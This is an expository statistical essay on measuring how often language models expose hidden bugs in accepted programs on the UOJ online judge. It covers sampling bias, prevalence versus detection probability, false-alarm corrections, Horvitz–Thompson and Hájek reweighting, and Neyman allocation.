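Per-problem counts would settle how large the correction is. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) adapts a standard error from the social sciences to evaluations with grouped questions. It equals the ordinary standard error when results within a group are uncorrelated, and treats each group as a single observation when they are perfectly correlated. When each program is either broken or not, it amounts to

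$$\text{standard error}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_j\left(x_j-n_j r\right)^2},$$

where problem j has $n_j$ sampled programs, of which the model broke $x_j$, n is the total number of programs and r is the overall discovery rate. This estimate tends to be too small when there are few groups, and *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50. The hack-weighted sample has enough, because a limit of ten hacks per problem means that 1,046 hacks must cover at least 105 problems.

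### Attempts mattered more than the tilt

Xu and colleagues report "over 10%" for the hack-weighted sample and attribute it to "test-time scaling", their term for giving a model many attempts per program. They show the number of attempts and the cost only on a chart.

Because the programs are the same, the rise from 5.32% to over 10% comes from extra attempts, not from selection. The rise is at least 4.7 points, about four times the gap between the two samples. Comparing the "over 10%" with the uniform sample's 4.12% mixes the effects of selection and extra attempts. That ratio is at least 2.4, combining a factor of 1.29 from hack-weighting with a factor of at least 1.9 from the extra attempts.

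The number of attempts also seems to matter more than feedback between them. In a separate experiment on known covert errors, Xu and colleagues showed GPT-OSS-120B the result of each failed attempt before it tried again. Over ten turns, its success rate stayed close to that of ten independent attempts.

They report no uniform rate at the larger budget. Dividing 10% by 1.29 gives 7.8%, but nothing guarantees that the ratio stays the same as k grows. Two invented scenarios both match the observed rates at ten attempts:

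| Scenario | Hack-weighted, k = 10 | Uniform, k = 10 | Hack-weighted, k = 100 | Uniform, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tilt selects more breakable programs | 5.3% | 4.1% | 11.5% | 8.9% |
| The tilt selects programs that are easier to break | 5.3% | 4.1% | 11.5% | 11.4% |

In the top row, the model can break 11.5% of the hack-weighted programs and 8.9% of the uniform ones, with a 6% chance per attempt in both samples. In the bottom row, it can break 11.5% of the programs in either sample, but its chance per attempt is 6% in the hack-weighted sample and 4.3% in the uniform one. The gap in the bottom row disappears with enough attempts.

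Running the uniform sample at 100 attempts per program would distinguish these two cases and, at the token counts above, would cost about $305. The cost of much larger budgets is less clear. Xu and colleagues estimate about $1 per program beyond 20,000 attempts, or $100,000 a year for UOJ's roughly 100,000 submissions, compared with less than $500 for ordinary judging. But their token counts imply about $12.50 per program for 20,000 attempts by GPT-OSS-120B. Stopping at the first success could explain the lower figure for programs with known bugs, but it saves little on accepted submissions.

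### Why the tilt made so little difference

Past hacks were supposed to lead the model to problems with many undiscovered bugs, yet they raised its discovery rate by only 29%. A short piece of algebra narrows down the reasons. Let $w_j=h_j/N_j$ be the number of hacks per accepted submission for problem j, and let $r_j$ be the share of its accepted submissions that the model breaks. If the uniform sample represents all of UOJ and re-judging removed few programs, then

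$$\frac{\text{hack-weighted rate}}{\text{uniform rate}}=1+\text{corr}(w,r)\times\frac{\text{sd}(w)}{\text{mean}(w)}\times\frac{\text{sd}(r)}{\text{mean}(r)},$$

where the averages run over all accepted submissions. The product on the right is therefore about 0.29. If both standard deviations were one and a half times their means, the correlation would be only 0.13. Break rates do vary a lot between problems, at least in the hack-weighted sample. So either the number of hacks per submission varies little, or it is a poor guide to which programs the model can break.

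Xu and colleagues did not investigate this, and the explanations that follow are inferences.

Hack counts may largely reflect popularity. A problem with 1,000 accepted submissions offers more targets than one with 100, so it might collect ten hacks while the other collects one. The procedure would then take 50 programs from the first and five from the second, or 5% of the accepted submissions in each case. If this held across the site, the "hack-weighted" sample would be almost uniform. The limit of ten hacks per problem further weakens the weighting toward heavily hacked problems, because a problem with 60 hacks supplies no more programs than one with ten.

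Another possibility is that hacks use up the bugs they are supposed to indicate. In ordinary software, past bugs usually predict future ones. *Forecasting the risk of software choices* (2024) lists this among the standard assumptions of research on security vulnerabilities in software libraries. *Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* (2019) found that 47% of the components with at least three known defects had a fourth, and that the chance of another defect rose with the number already found, until that number was quite high.

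On UOJ, by contrast, every successful hack becomes a test for all programs written for the same problem. Suppose problem A has weak tests, and 20 of its 100 accepted submissions have hidden bugs, of five equally common kinds. Users find four kinds, and re-judging removes the 16 affected programs, leaving 4 faulty programs among 84, or 4.8%. Problem B has strong tests and no hacks, and 4 of its 100 accepted submissions are faulty. Problem A's rate of hidden bugs has fallen from five times B's to 1.2 times B's, but its hack count still makes it look much worse.

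*An empirical study of Linespots* (2020) describes a bug-prediction method that ranks files by their past faults but gives old faults less weight, so that repaired files move down the list. A similar weighting might improve the choice of UOJ problems, though the number of programs a hack removed would matter more than its date.

Differences in problem difficulty could also hide a real effect of hack-weighting. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-120B, with one attempt, broke 57.58% of the programs with known covert errors on Easy problems and 11.85% of those on Ultrahard ones. Easy problems normally attract more accepted submissions, so they probably account for a larger share of the uniform sample than of the hack-weighted one. If the uniform sample were spread evenly over the four difficulty levels, and the remaining bugs were as easy to expose as the known ones, one attempt would expose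 about 31% of its bugs, compared with 20% in the hack-weighted sample. A ratio of 1.29 in finds would then mean that the hack-weighted programs were about twice as likely to contain a bug. With ten attempts, the adjustment would probably be smaller but in the same direction.

A table listing each problem's accepted submissions, hacks, difficulty level, and number of programs sampled and broken in each sample would help to decide between these explanations. If popularity is the main reason, hacks per accepted submission should be roughly constant across problems. If difficulty is the main reason, the gap between hacked and unhacked problems should widen when only problems of the same difficulty level are compared.

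UOJ's administrators could test whether hacks use up bugs without using a model. For each problem, they could count the programs that pass the original tests and fail only on the Extra Tests, which would show how many faulty programs the hacks removed.

### What the uniform rate describes

A uniform sample of submissions weights each problem by its number of accepted submissions rather than equally. Suppose a site has two problems, and the model breaks 2% of the 900 accepted submissions to the more popular one and 20% of the 100 accepted submissions to the other. A uniform sample of submissions gives a rate of 3.8% on average, while the average over problems is 11%. If the less popular problem has seven of the site's ten hacks, a hack-weighted sample gives 14.6% on average.

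The 3.8% estimates how often the model would break a typical accepted program, which is what a student might want to know. The administrator of an online judge who wants to know how well the tests for a typical problem hold up needs the 11% instead. UOJ-Bench's 4.12% is the same kind of figure as the 3.8%, and Xu and colleagues give no equivalent of the 11%.

The share of problems with at least one faulty program is yet another measure. In the older AtCoder audit that Hort and Moonen describe, it was 43.1%, yet the auditors published only 3,043 faulty solutions, or 0.6% of those they examined. The published solutions are only some of the faulty ones, so the true share of faulty solutions is higher than 0.6%. But each problem had 577 accepted solutions on average, and a problem counted toward the 43.1% if even one of them was faulty.

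Xu and colleagues describe their uniform sample in one short paragraph. They don't say whether the population is every accepted submission on UOJ or only those to problems that meet the benchmark's format rules, and they don't mention re-judging. If they drew 5,000 programs and re-judging removed 2.9% of them, about 4,854 would remain. That loss would be close to the 3.3% shortfall in the other sample, but this explanation is a guess.

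The UOJ-Bench paper also does not say whether near-copies were removed. One user can have several accepted versions of the same program, and a uniform draw counts each of them. When Deng and colleagues built a benchmark from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), they removed repeated submissions by the same author and programs that were identical after standardising details such as variable names and spacing.

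The order of the two runs could also matter. Xu and colleagues uploaded some of the model's zero-day hacks to the live site. If they drew the uniform sample afterwards, those hacks had already removed some faulty programs from the accepted set, which would lower the uniform rate and make hack-weighted sampling look more effective than it was. They call the uniform run an "additional evaluation", which suggests that it came later, but they give no dates.

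### Newer models

In the paper's June 2026 text, Xu and colleagues promise to include the uniform result "in the final version". The paper's page at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has the same abstract and no new zero-day figures. Xu and colleagues also ran Gemini-3-pro-preview and GPT-5 on the hack-weighted sample, but report a uniform rate only for GPT-OSS-120B.

Newer models are much better at exposing known covert errors. In October 2026, Deng and colleagues reported one-attempt success rates of 77.01% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 67.06% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 1,046 programs. GPT-OSS-120B scored 20.07% in their tests, close to its original 20.17%, so their setup is unlikely to explain the newer models' higher scores. They did not run any model on either zero-day sample. A model that exposes nearly four times as many known bugs per attempt would probably break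 more than 4.12% of the uniform sample, but not necessarily four times as many programs, because only the faulty ones can be broken.

Deng and colleagues did find bugs in accepted programs elsewhere. Their own model broke a USACO submission that had received a full score. It found a loop whose running time grew with the square of the size of the largest group of identical cows, then put all 200,000 cows in one group, which made the program run 40 billion steps. They describe two such cases but don't report how many of their benchmark's 300 accepted programs the model broke.

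## Separating how many programs are wrong from how often the model finds the error

UOJ-Bench's uniform rate of 4.12% depends on both how many of the accepted programs were wrong and how often the model found the error in a wrong one. The experiment did not measure these separately. A weak model on a site with many wrong programs can have the same discovery rate as a strong model on a site with few.

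### Prevalence times detection probability

Prevalence is the share of examined programs that contain a bug, found or not. Detection probability is the chance that the model exposes the bug within k attempts, given that the program has one. Suppose a sample has M programs, B of them buggy, and let $d_i$ be the detection probability for buggy program i. If the checks on each hack are sound, correct programs never add to the finds, so the expected discovery rate is

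$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{\text{buggy }i}d_i=\frac{B}{M}\times\frac{1}{B}\sum_{\text{buggy }i}d_i=\text{prevalence}\times\text{average detection probability}.$$

The discovery rate is the prevalence of bugs multiplied by the average probability of detecting them, for any mix of easy and hard bugs. A prevalence of 8% with a detection probability of 50% gives a discovery rate of 4%, and so does a prevalence of 40% with a detection probability of 10%.

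More attempts change only the probability that the model detects an existing bug, but a different sample of programs can change both that probability and the share of programs that are buggy. Suppose a site has two problems with 500 accepted submissions each. For problem A, 10% of the submissions are buggy and the model exposes 80% of the bugs. For problem B, 20% are buggy and the model exposes 20% of the bugs.

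| Sample | Prevalence | Average detection probability | Discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 15% | 40% | 6.0% |
| Four from A for every one from B | 12% | 60% | 7.2% |
| Four from B for every one from A | 18% | 27% | 4.8% |

The sample with the most programs with bugs has the lowest discovery rate. The 5.32% for the hack-weighted UOJ sample could therefore mean that it had more bugs than the uniform sample, that its bugs were easier to expose, or that it had more bugs but they were harder to expose.

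Detection probability varies a lot between kinds of bug. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-120B, given one attempt at each known covert error, exposed 34% of those that crash the program, 22% of those that give a wrong answer and 13% of those that exceed the time limit. Gemini-3-pro-preview broke 60% of the programs written for problems it could solve, and 30% of the rest. A sample with more slow programs, or more problems beyond the model's ability, would probably have a lower discovery rate even if it had just as many bugs.

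### Sets in which every program is wrong

If every program in a set is wrong, the prevalence is 1 and the success rate equals the average detection probability. This applies to UOJ-Bench's 1,046 known covert errors, which Xu and colleagues call the "Hard" hacking set. GPT-OSS-120B's 20.17% and Gemini's 44.17% are therefore detection probabilities at one attempt, and Gemini's 93 out of 100 is a detection probability at up to 100 attempts. None of them is a discovery rate, which also depends on prevalence. If 8% of accepted programs had bugs, all as easy to expose as the known ones, 100 attempts by Gemini at every accepted program would break about 7.4% of all accepted programs.

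Similar benchmarks contain different kinds of wrong programs, so their success rates aren't comparable with UOJ-Bench's or with each other. REFUTE, a 2025 benchmark, has 324 wrong programs, but Xu and colleagues found that only 42 have covert errors. The other 282 fail the judge's standard tests, so a success rate on REFUTE mostly measures how often a model finds errors that ordinary testing already catches.

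Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate Reliable Test Case Generators?*, also used overt errors. For each of 208 problems, they took five programs that passed at least 60% of the judge's tests but not all of them. They kept only problems that OpenAI's o1-mini solved on the first try, which probably made the errors easier for models to find. Most models still broke fewer than 60% of the programs in one attempt. Six experienced student programmers with a 15-minute limit did better.

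Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, collected about 6,000 pairs of a problem and a program in which the program was labelled "wrong" but had passed the tests in CodeContests+, a public dataset. Their bug-finding agent can run the target program and gets up to five rounds of feedback. It broke 64.83% of the programs with DeepSeek V3.2 and 51.40% with GPT-5-Mini. With DeepSeek's step-by-step reasoning switched off, the figure fell to 23.76%. These percentages are also detection probabilities, but for bugs that the official judge's tests can catch and the CodeContests+ tests missed. They aren't values of pass@5, because each round builds on the failures before it.

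Codehacks, Hort and Moonen's collection of Codeforces hacks, has a similar problem. By their counts, 393,382 of 1,002,339 hacking attempts (39%) succeeded. This rate does not measure the prevalence of bugs on Codeforces, because people try to hack programs in which they think they have spotted a mistake, and during a contest they lose points for a failed hack. Nor does it measure the probability of detecting a bug, because some of the programs that survived were correct.

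The collection leaves out 104,765 of the successful hacks because Codeforces shortens long inputs, which makes those hacks impossible to reproduce. Hort and Moonen note that pushing a program past its time limit often takes an input as long as the rules allow. The collection therefore probably under-represents slow programs, which were the hardest for models to break on UOJ.

### Newer models on the known errors

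In their October 2026 results, Deng and colleagues split the detection probability on the Hard set into steps. The model first classifies the program as right or wrong. If it answers that the program is wrong, it writes a short program that generates an input. That generator must run, the input must be legal, and the target must fail on it. Each percentage below is a share of the cases that passed the previous step, and the last column is the product of these percentages.

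| Model | Wrote a generator | Generator ran | Input was legal | Target failed | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.1% | 89.3% | 90.0% | 30.0% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.3% | 100% | 99.1% | 89.9% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.1% | 99.4% | 98.9% | 88.0% | 77.0% |

Most of the improvement since GPT-OSS-120B comes from the last step. GPT-OSS-120B usually wrote a legal input, but the wrong one.

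Claude Opus 4.8 lost most of its points at the first step, because it attacked only about three-quarters of these wrong programs. Xu and colleagues' original prompt told the model that the code was buggy, whereas Deng and colleagues' models had to judge that for themselves. A prompt that asked for an attack on every program might raise Opus 4.8's score, though the programs it skipped may be the harder ones.

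Running tests in a sandbox more than doubled the share of the Hard set that DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview broke, from 22.03% by reading alone to 49.35%.

For the strongest model, covert errors are now barely harder than overt ones. GPT-5.5 broke 78.71% of UOJ-Bench's programs with overt errors and 77.01% of those with covert errors. GPT-OSS-120B broke 29.09% of the programs with overt errors and 20.07% of those with covert errors.

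### How many accepted programs are wrong

Hort and Moonen's 43.1% for AtCoder is a share of problems, not of submissions. The abstract of the original audit, Liu and colleagues' *Who Judges the Judge* (2023), gives 43.4%, or about 408 of 939 problems, and reports 3,440 bugs. In the accompanying dataset, *TrickyBugs* (2023), a "bug" is a wrong solution that was accepted, so the auditors found errors in about 0.64% of the 541,552 solutions.

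Converting one share into the other requires knowing how the bugs are spread across problems. If each of a problem's N accepted solutions had the same independent chance q of being wrong, the share of problems with at least one wrong solution would be

$$1-(1-q)^N,$$

which is the pass@k formula with solutions in place of attempts. With q = 0.64% and the audit's average of 577 solutions per problem, the formula gives 97%. The auditors found only 43%, so the wrong solutions were concentrated on some of the problems, with about eight on each affected problem. (Unequal numbers of solutions per problem also lower the share.) If the bugs had been spread evenly, a prevalence of just 0.1% would have been enough to affect 44% of the problems.

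Random tests miss some bugs, so the true share of wrong programs is at least 0.64% and may be much higher. In the newer AtCoder audit by Xie and colleagues, five AI agents together confirmed bugs in 906 of 20,375 accepted submissions, or 4.4%. The two audits covered different samples of problems and programs, so better detection may explain only part of the gap.

TrickyBugs can also serve as a set of programs that are all wrong. *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs* (2024) tests its bug-finding method on 366 programs from it and on 151 AI-written programs that also have known bugs. The share of these programs in which the method finds a bug is a detection probability. It does not measure how rare such programs were among the solutions the auditors searched.

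Shi and colleagues provide some evidence for programs that language models write. They added the inputs from their successful hacks to the tests and retested the models' solutions. DeepSeek V3.2's pass rate at one attempt fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, so about 2% of the solutions that had passed were wrong. The pass rate of a weaker model, Qwen3-32B without step-by-step reasoning, fell from 51.0% to 47.5%, so about 7% of its passing solutions were wrong. Both percentages of wrong solutions are also lower bounds.

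### From a discovery rate of 4.12% to a prevalence

Dividing the discovery rate by the detection probability gives the prevalence. If GPT-OSS-120B exposes half of all bugs within ten attempts, the uniform rate implies

$$\text{prevalence}=\frac{4.12\%}{0.5}\approx 8.2\%.$$

About 400 of the 4,854 programs in the uniform sample would then have had bugs, and the model would have found 200 of them.

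The 50% is an assumption. GPT-OSS-120B's one-attempt rate on the known errors is consistent with a ten-attempt rate anywhere from 20% to 89%, depending on how much its chance of success varies between programs. Xu and colleagues show the actual curve only on a chart.

Even an exact figure for the share of known bugs that the model can expose might not apply to unknown bugs, because the bugs people find are probably the easier ones. Suppose half of all bugs are easy and half are hard. People expose 80% of the easy bugs and 20% of the hard ones, and the model does the same, independently within each group. Of every 100 bugs, people find 40 easy and 10 hard ones, and the model can expose 34 of those 50, or 68%. People miss the other 10 easy and 40 hard bugs, and the model can expose only 16 of those 50, or 32%. An evaluator who used the 68% measured on known bugs would divide 4.12% by 0.68 and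 estimate a prevalence of 6.1%, when the true figure was 12.9%.

UOJ's re-judging after each hack makes this effect stronger, because it leaves only the programs whose bugs nobody's input has triggered.

The remaining bugs might also not be so hard to find. UOJ receives roughly 100,000 submissions a year but has recorded only 2,193 successful hacks by users in its history, so many accepted programs have probably never been read carefully by a person, and some may contain easy bugs that nobody looked for. The known errors also come disproportionately from difficult problems, where GPT-OSS-120B does worse than it would on a typical accepted program.

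The hack-weighted sample provides a check that doesn't depend on known bugs. With a larger number of attempts, GPT-OSS-120B broke over 10% of those programs, so more than 10% of them had bugs. At ten attempts it had broken 5.32%, so its average detection probability at ten attempts was less than 5.32/10, or 53%. Every bug that the larger run missed would lower that figure. An assumption of 50% is therefore correct for this sample only if the larger run found almost every bug. That seems unlikely, because the model exposes a fifth of known covert errors per attempt, and Gemini fails to expose some known errors even in 100 attempts.

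If the detection probability was similar in the uniform sample, 8.2% is more likely too low than too high. A better estimate would need bugs that weren't chosen because people had already found them, or a second, independent search whose overlap with the first could be used to estimate how many bugs both missed.

### Correcting for false alarms

The division above assumes that every find is real. Let f be the false-alarm rate, the share of correct programs that the evaluator wrongly counts as broken within k attempts. With π for the prevalence and d for the average detection probability, the observed discovery rate r is

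$$r=\pi d+(1-\pi)f,$$

and solving for π gives

$$\pi=\frac{r-f}{d-f}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate the prevalence of a disease from an imperfect test. With r = 4.12%, d = 50% and f = 1%, the prevalence is 3.12/49, or about 6.4%, instead of 8.2%.

| Detection probability | No false alarms | 0.1% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.2% | 5.0% | 3.9% |
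| 50% | 8.2% | 8.1% | 6.4% |
| 25% | 16.5% | 16.1% | 13.0% |
| 10% | 41.2% | 40.6% | 34.7% |

Sampling error affects the estimate less than the choice of row does. The 95% interval for the prevalence runs from 7.1% to 9.4% if the programs are independent, there are no false alarms, and d is exactly 50%.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce many false finds, because correct programs greatly outnumber buggy ones. At a prevalence of 6.4%, the uniform sample would contain about 4,545 correct programs, and the model would wrongly flag about 45 of them. Nearly a quarter of its 200 finds would then be false.

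UOJ's false-alarm rate is probably far below 1%, because its judge checks every input and runs the reference solution. Shi and colleagues, who used similar checks, had expert programmers inspect 600 of their agent's successful hacks. All 600 had legal inputs and made the target fail as claimed, so the true share of bad hacks is probably below 0.5%. If UOJ's share were the same, at most about one of the 200 finds would be false. The comparison is imperfect because Shi and colleagues' targets were all wrong already, so their inspection couldn't show how often the procedure marks a correct program as wrong.

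Weaker checks could easily produce a much higher rate. Shi and colleagues found that 28.6% of the test inputs in CodeContests, an older public dataset, broke the rules of their problems. A correct program can fail on an illegal input, since its author had no reason to handle it. To prevent this, Shi and colleagues' agent tests its own input validator before it tries to break any program. It submits illegal inputs that the validator should reject and unusual legal ones that it should accept, then repairs the validator if it gets any wrong.

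Relying on the model's classifications alone would be worse still. In the harder part of the USACO benchmark that Deng and colleagues built, GPT-5.5 classified 19.5% of the correct programs as wrong. It also classified as wrong 89.9% of the UOJ programs known to contain covert errors. If both rates applied to a site where 8% of accepted programs are buggy, GPT-5.5 would classify 25% of the programs as wrong, and only 29% of those would have a bug.

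The Rogan–Gladen formula could recover the 8%, but only with a very accurate value for f. Using 22% instead of 19.5% would lower the estimate to 4.6%.

### Why more attempts can raise false alarms

If confirmation is imperfect, each extra attempt is another chance to condemn a correct program. With an independent false-alarm probability of $f_1$ per attempt, the false-alarm rate after k attempts is

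$$f_k=1-(1-f_1)^k.$$

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 programs, 50 have a bug that the model has a 30% chance of exposing on each attempt, and each attempt at a correct program has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm.

| Attempts per program | Buggy programs found | Correct programs counted as broken | Reported discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 49 | 9 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 50 | 90 | 14.0% |

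The real finds stop at 50 because there are no more bugs to find, while the false finds keep accumulating. By 100 attempts, the reported rate is nearly three times the prevalence, and most finds are false. A curve that keeps rising with k is therefore good evidence of more bugs only if the confirmation is sound.

Timing is a plausible source of such random errors. A correct program that runs close to its time limit may occasionally exceed it because the judge's machine is busy, and each additional large input raises the chance of this. Deng and colleagues judged each accepted program in their benchmark several times to catch verdicts that changed in this way. Rerunning a time-limit hack before counting it would remove most of these false alarms.

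Other false alarms come from a fixed flaw, such as an error in one problem's reference solution. In the AtCoder audit, one problem probably produced 123 false alarms of this kind. More attempts make the model more likely to hit such a flaw, but the false alarms level off once they include every correct program the flaw can affect. Rerunning the same hack doesn't help, because the flaw produces the same false alarm each time.

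Both d and f change with k, so an evaluator who applies the formula to a rate at 100 attempts needs their values at 100 attempts. To estimate f, the evaluator gives the model 100 attempts at each program in a set that is almost certainly correct, such as solutions that several experts have checked, and counts how many of these programs the judge reports as broken.

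## Reweighting a sample that was drawn unevenly

An uneven sample can still give the right rate for a whole site if the evaluator knows every program's inclusion probability and gives more weight to programs that were less likely to be sampled. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general method in 1952.

Take an invented site with three problems. The evaluator draws five programs for every past hack, as Xu and colleagues did on UOJ.

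| Problem | Past hacks | Accepted submissions | Programs the model would break | Discovery rate | Programs drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 400 | 40 | 10% | 50 |
| B | 2 | 1,600 | 64 | 4% | 10 |
| C | 0 | 2,000 | 20 | 1% | 0 |

The model would break 124 of the 4,000 programs, so the true rate is 3.1%. It would break an average of 5.4 of the 60 programs in the sample, or 9.0%.

### Dividing by the inclusion probability

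Let $y_i$ be 1 if the model breaks program i within k attempts and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\pi_i$ be the program's inclusion probability. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the number of programs the model would break is a sum over the sample S:

$$\hat{Y}=\sum_{i\in S}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Dividing $\hat{Y}$ by the number of programs in the population gives the rate. A program from problem A has an inclusion probability of 50/400, or 1/8, so it gets a weight of 8. A program from problem B has a probability of 10/1,600, so it gets a weight of 160. The model breaks an average of 5 sampled programs from A and 0.4 from B, so the average estimate is 5 × 8 + 0.4 × 160 = 104, which equals the number of programs the model would break in all of A and B. Those two problems have 2,000 accepted submissions, so the reweighted rate is 104/2,000, or 5.2%.

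The proof takes one line. Let $I_i$ be 1 if program i enters the sample and 0 otherwise, so that its expected value is $\pi_i$. Then, summing over the whole population U,

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{Y}]=\sum_{i\in U}\mathbb{E}[I_i]\,\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}=\sum_{i\in U}\pi_i\,\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}=\sum_{i\in U}y_i.$$

The conditions in *Unequal-probability distributional balance and the Horvitz-Thompson estimator* (2026) are that every $\pi_i$ is known and greater than zero. The draws don't have to be independent.

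Reweighting would also still give the right rate on average if past hacks turned out to be useless for finding bugs. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a similar case, a daily sample of online content in which a machine-learning score helps set each item's chance of being drawn. If the score becomes less accurate, the confidence intervals can widen, but the estimate is still right on average because the weights use the actual draw probabilities.

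Without weights, the bias persists however large the sample is, as in the library example. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) demonstrates this with PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. The experiment oversampled replies that people had rejected and estimated average satisfaction without weights. A moderate bias remained as the sample grew, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. The paper also points out that nobody can use the labels alone to detect such a selection or check a correction for it.

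### Weight programs, not attempts

Each program has a single inclusion probability, and all of its attempts enter the sample together. The evaluator should therefore calculate pass@k for each program first, then weight the result. If there are more than k attempts, $y_i$ becomes the unbiased pass@k estimate for the program, a number between 0 and 1. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate remains unbiased because $y_i$ is correct on average over the attempts and the weighted sum is correct on average over the draws of programs.

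Weighting single attempts, rather than each program's pass@k estimate, repeats the pooling error. Suppose the evaluator makes 20 attempts at one program from A and 20 at one from B. Three attempts succeed on the program from A and none on the program from B. The pass@10 estimates are 89.5% and 0%, and their average, with weights of 8 for A and 160 for B, is 4.3%. If the evaluator weights the attempts instead, the success rate per attempt is 0.71%, which the formula for ten attempts converts to 6.9%.

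### When the population size is unknown

To get a rate from the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, the evaluator has to divide by the population size, which may be unknown. On UOJ the relevant population is the programs that pass today's tests. Re-judging a sample shows which of its programs still pass but gives no exact count for the rest of the site. The Hájek estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead:

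$$\hat{r}=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_{i\in S}1/\pi_i}.$$

Suppose re-judging removes five of the 50 programs from A and one of the ten from B. The remaining weights add up to 45 × 8 + 9 × 160 = 1,800, which estimates how many programs in A and B still pass. If the model breaks four of the remaining programs from A and one from B, the weighted finds total 192 and the Hájek rate is 192 / 1,800, or 10.7%. Dividing by the original 2,000 would give 9.6%, which is too low for the programs that still pass. Before re-judging, the weights add up to exactly 2,000, so both methods give the same rate.

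The Hájek form is also less distorted when a very unlikely unit enters the sample. *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (2021) gives an example with ten units, one of which has an inclusion probability of 1 in 100,000. If that unit is sampled, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the mean jumps from 0.8 to about 10,000. The Hájek estimate changes far less because the unit's weight is also added to its denominator. It is a weighted average, so it can never exceed the largest value in the sample.

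The Hájek estimator has a small bias, which *Worth Weighting?* (2017) shows shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for a sample of expected size $n$. The standard error shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so in a large sample the bias is small by comparison. The Hájek estimator also usually has the lower variance, though *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) notes exceptions. One is a design in which the inclusion probabilities are nearly proportional to the results, since every $y_i/\pi_i$ is then about the same.

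### Programs that could not enter the sample

The reweighted 5.2% applies only to problems A and B, not to the whole site. Problem C has no past hacks, so its programs have an inclusion probability of zero.

No choice of weights can fix this. If the model broke none of C's 2,000 programs, the site's rate would be 2.6%, and if it broke all of them, the rate would be 52.6%. The sample of 60 would be the same in both cases, so any formula applied to it would give the same answer.

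An assumption from outside the sample can narrow that range. If programs for C break no more often than programs for B, the site's rate lies between 2.6% and 4.6%. The assumption is true here, but we can't test it with the sample. A few draws from C would be more useful than any such assumption.

### What large weights cost

The ten programs sampled from B represent 1,600, so each one that breaks adds eight percentage points to the estimate for A and B combined. About 66% of samples contain no broken program from B, and their estimates average 2%. One broken program from B raises that average to about 10%. The estimates average 5.2% over many samples, but nearly every sample gives an estimate that is below 4% or at least 8%.

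Leslie Kish's effective sample size summarises this loss. For weights $w_i=1/\pi_i$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}=\frac{2{,}000^2}{50\times 8^2+10\times 160^2}\approx 15.4.$$

Kish's formula implies that the 60 programs give about as much precision as 15 drawn uniformly from A and B, a design effect of 3.9. The formula assumes that results vary equally at every weight, but the heavily weighted programs here have a lower break rate and so vary less. The exact equivalent is about 19 programs. The standard error is 5.0 percentage points, against 2.9 for a uniform sample of 60 from the same two problems.

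Some evaluators cap the largest weights. Cutting B's weight from 160 to 40 lowers the standard error to 3.8 points but raises the average estimate from 5.2% to 7.0%. The cap is worthwhile in a sample this small because it reduces the typical total error from 5.0 points to 4.2. However, the 1.8-point bias doesn't shrink as the sample grows, so the cap isn't worthwhile in a large sample.

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, cap their weights for this reason. They predict a model's score on a new coding benchmark by reweighting its results on old ones. Nobody drew the old benchmarks with known probabilities, so they estimate the weights by modelling how common each kind of prompt is in the old and new sets. Across four CodeLlama models and nine benchmarks, the average error was 1.1% for code correctness scores and 2.15% for pass@1. The method assumes that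 every kind of prompt in the new benchmark could also have appeared in the old ones, a condition that problem C violates. An online judge can record the real inclusion probabilities when it draws the sample, so it doesn't need to estimate weights.

### Allocating draws to estimate the rate

Five draws per hack is a rule for finding bugs. An evaluator who mainly wants the site's discovery rate should spread the draws differently.

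In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the population into groups called strata, draws a random sample of fixed size from each, and averages their rates in proportion to the size of each stratum. Let stratum h have $N_h$ of the N programs, $n_h$ draws and a standard deviation of $S_h$ between its programs' results. If each sample is a small part of its stratum, the variance of the estimated rate is approximately

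$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_h\frac{N_h^2S_h^2}{n_h}.$$

The allocation that minimises this variance is named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. It follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\left(\sum_h\frac{N_h^2S_h^2}{n_h}\right)\left(\sum_h n_h\right)\ge\left(\sum_h N_hS_h\right)^2.$$

The total number of draws is fixed, and the right-hand side doesn't depend on how the evaluator divides them. The variance is therefore lowest when the two sides are equal, which happens when $n_h$ is proportional to $N_hS_h$. Larger strata and strata with more varied results get more draws.

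When each program is either broken or not, $S_h=\sqrt{r_h(1-r_h)}$ for a discovery rate of $r_h$. This gives 0.30 for A, 0.196 for B and 0.099 for C. Multiplying each value by the number of programs in its stratum gives 120, 314 and 199, so Neyman allocation divides 60 draws into about 11, 30 and 19.

| Allocation of 60 draws | A | B | C | Expected finds | Standard error of the site's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
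| Five per past hack | 50 | 10 | 0 | 5.4 | No valid estimate |
| In proportion to size | 6 | 24 | 30 | 1.9 | 2.2 points |
| Neyman | 11 | 30 | 19 | 2.5 | 2.0 points |
| Half by hacks, half by size | 28 | 17 | 15 | 3.6 | 2.4 points |

Neyman allocation helps only modestly. A sample allocated in proportion to stratum size would need 70 draws to match the precision Neyman allocation achieves with 60.

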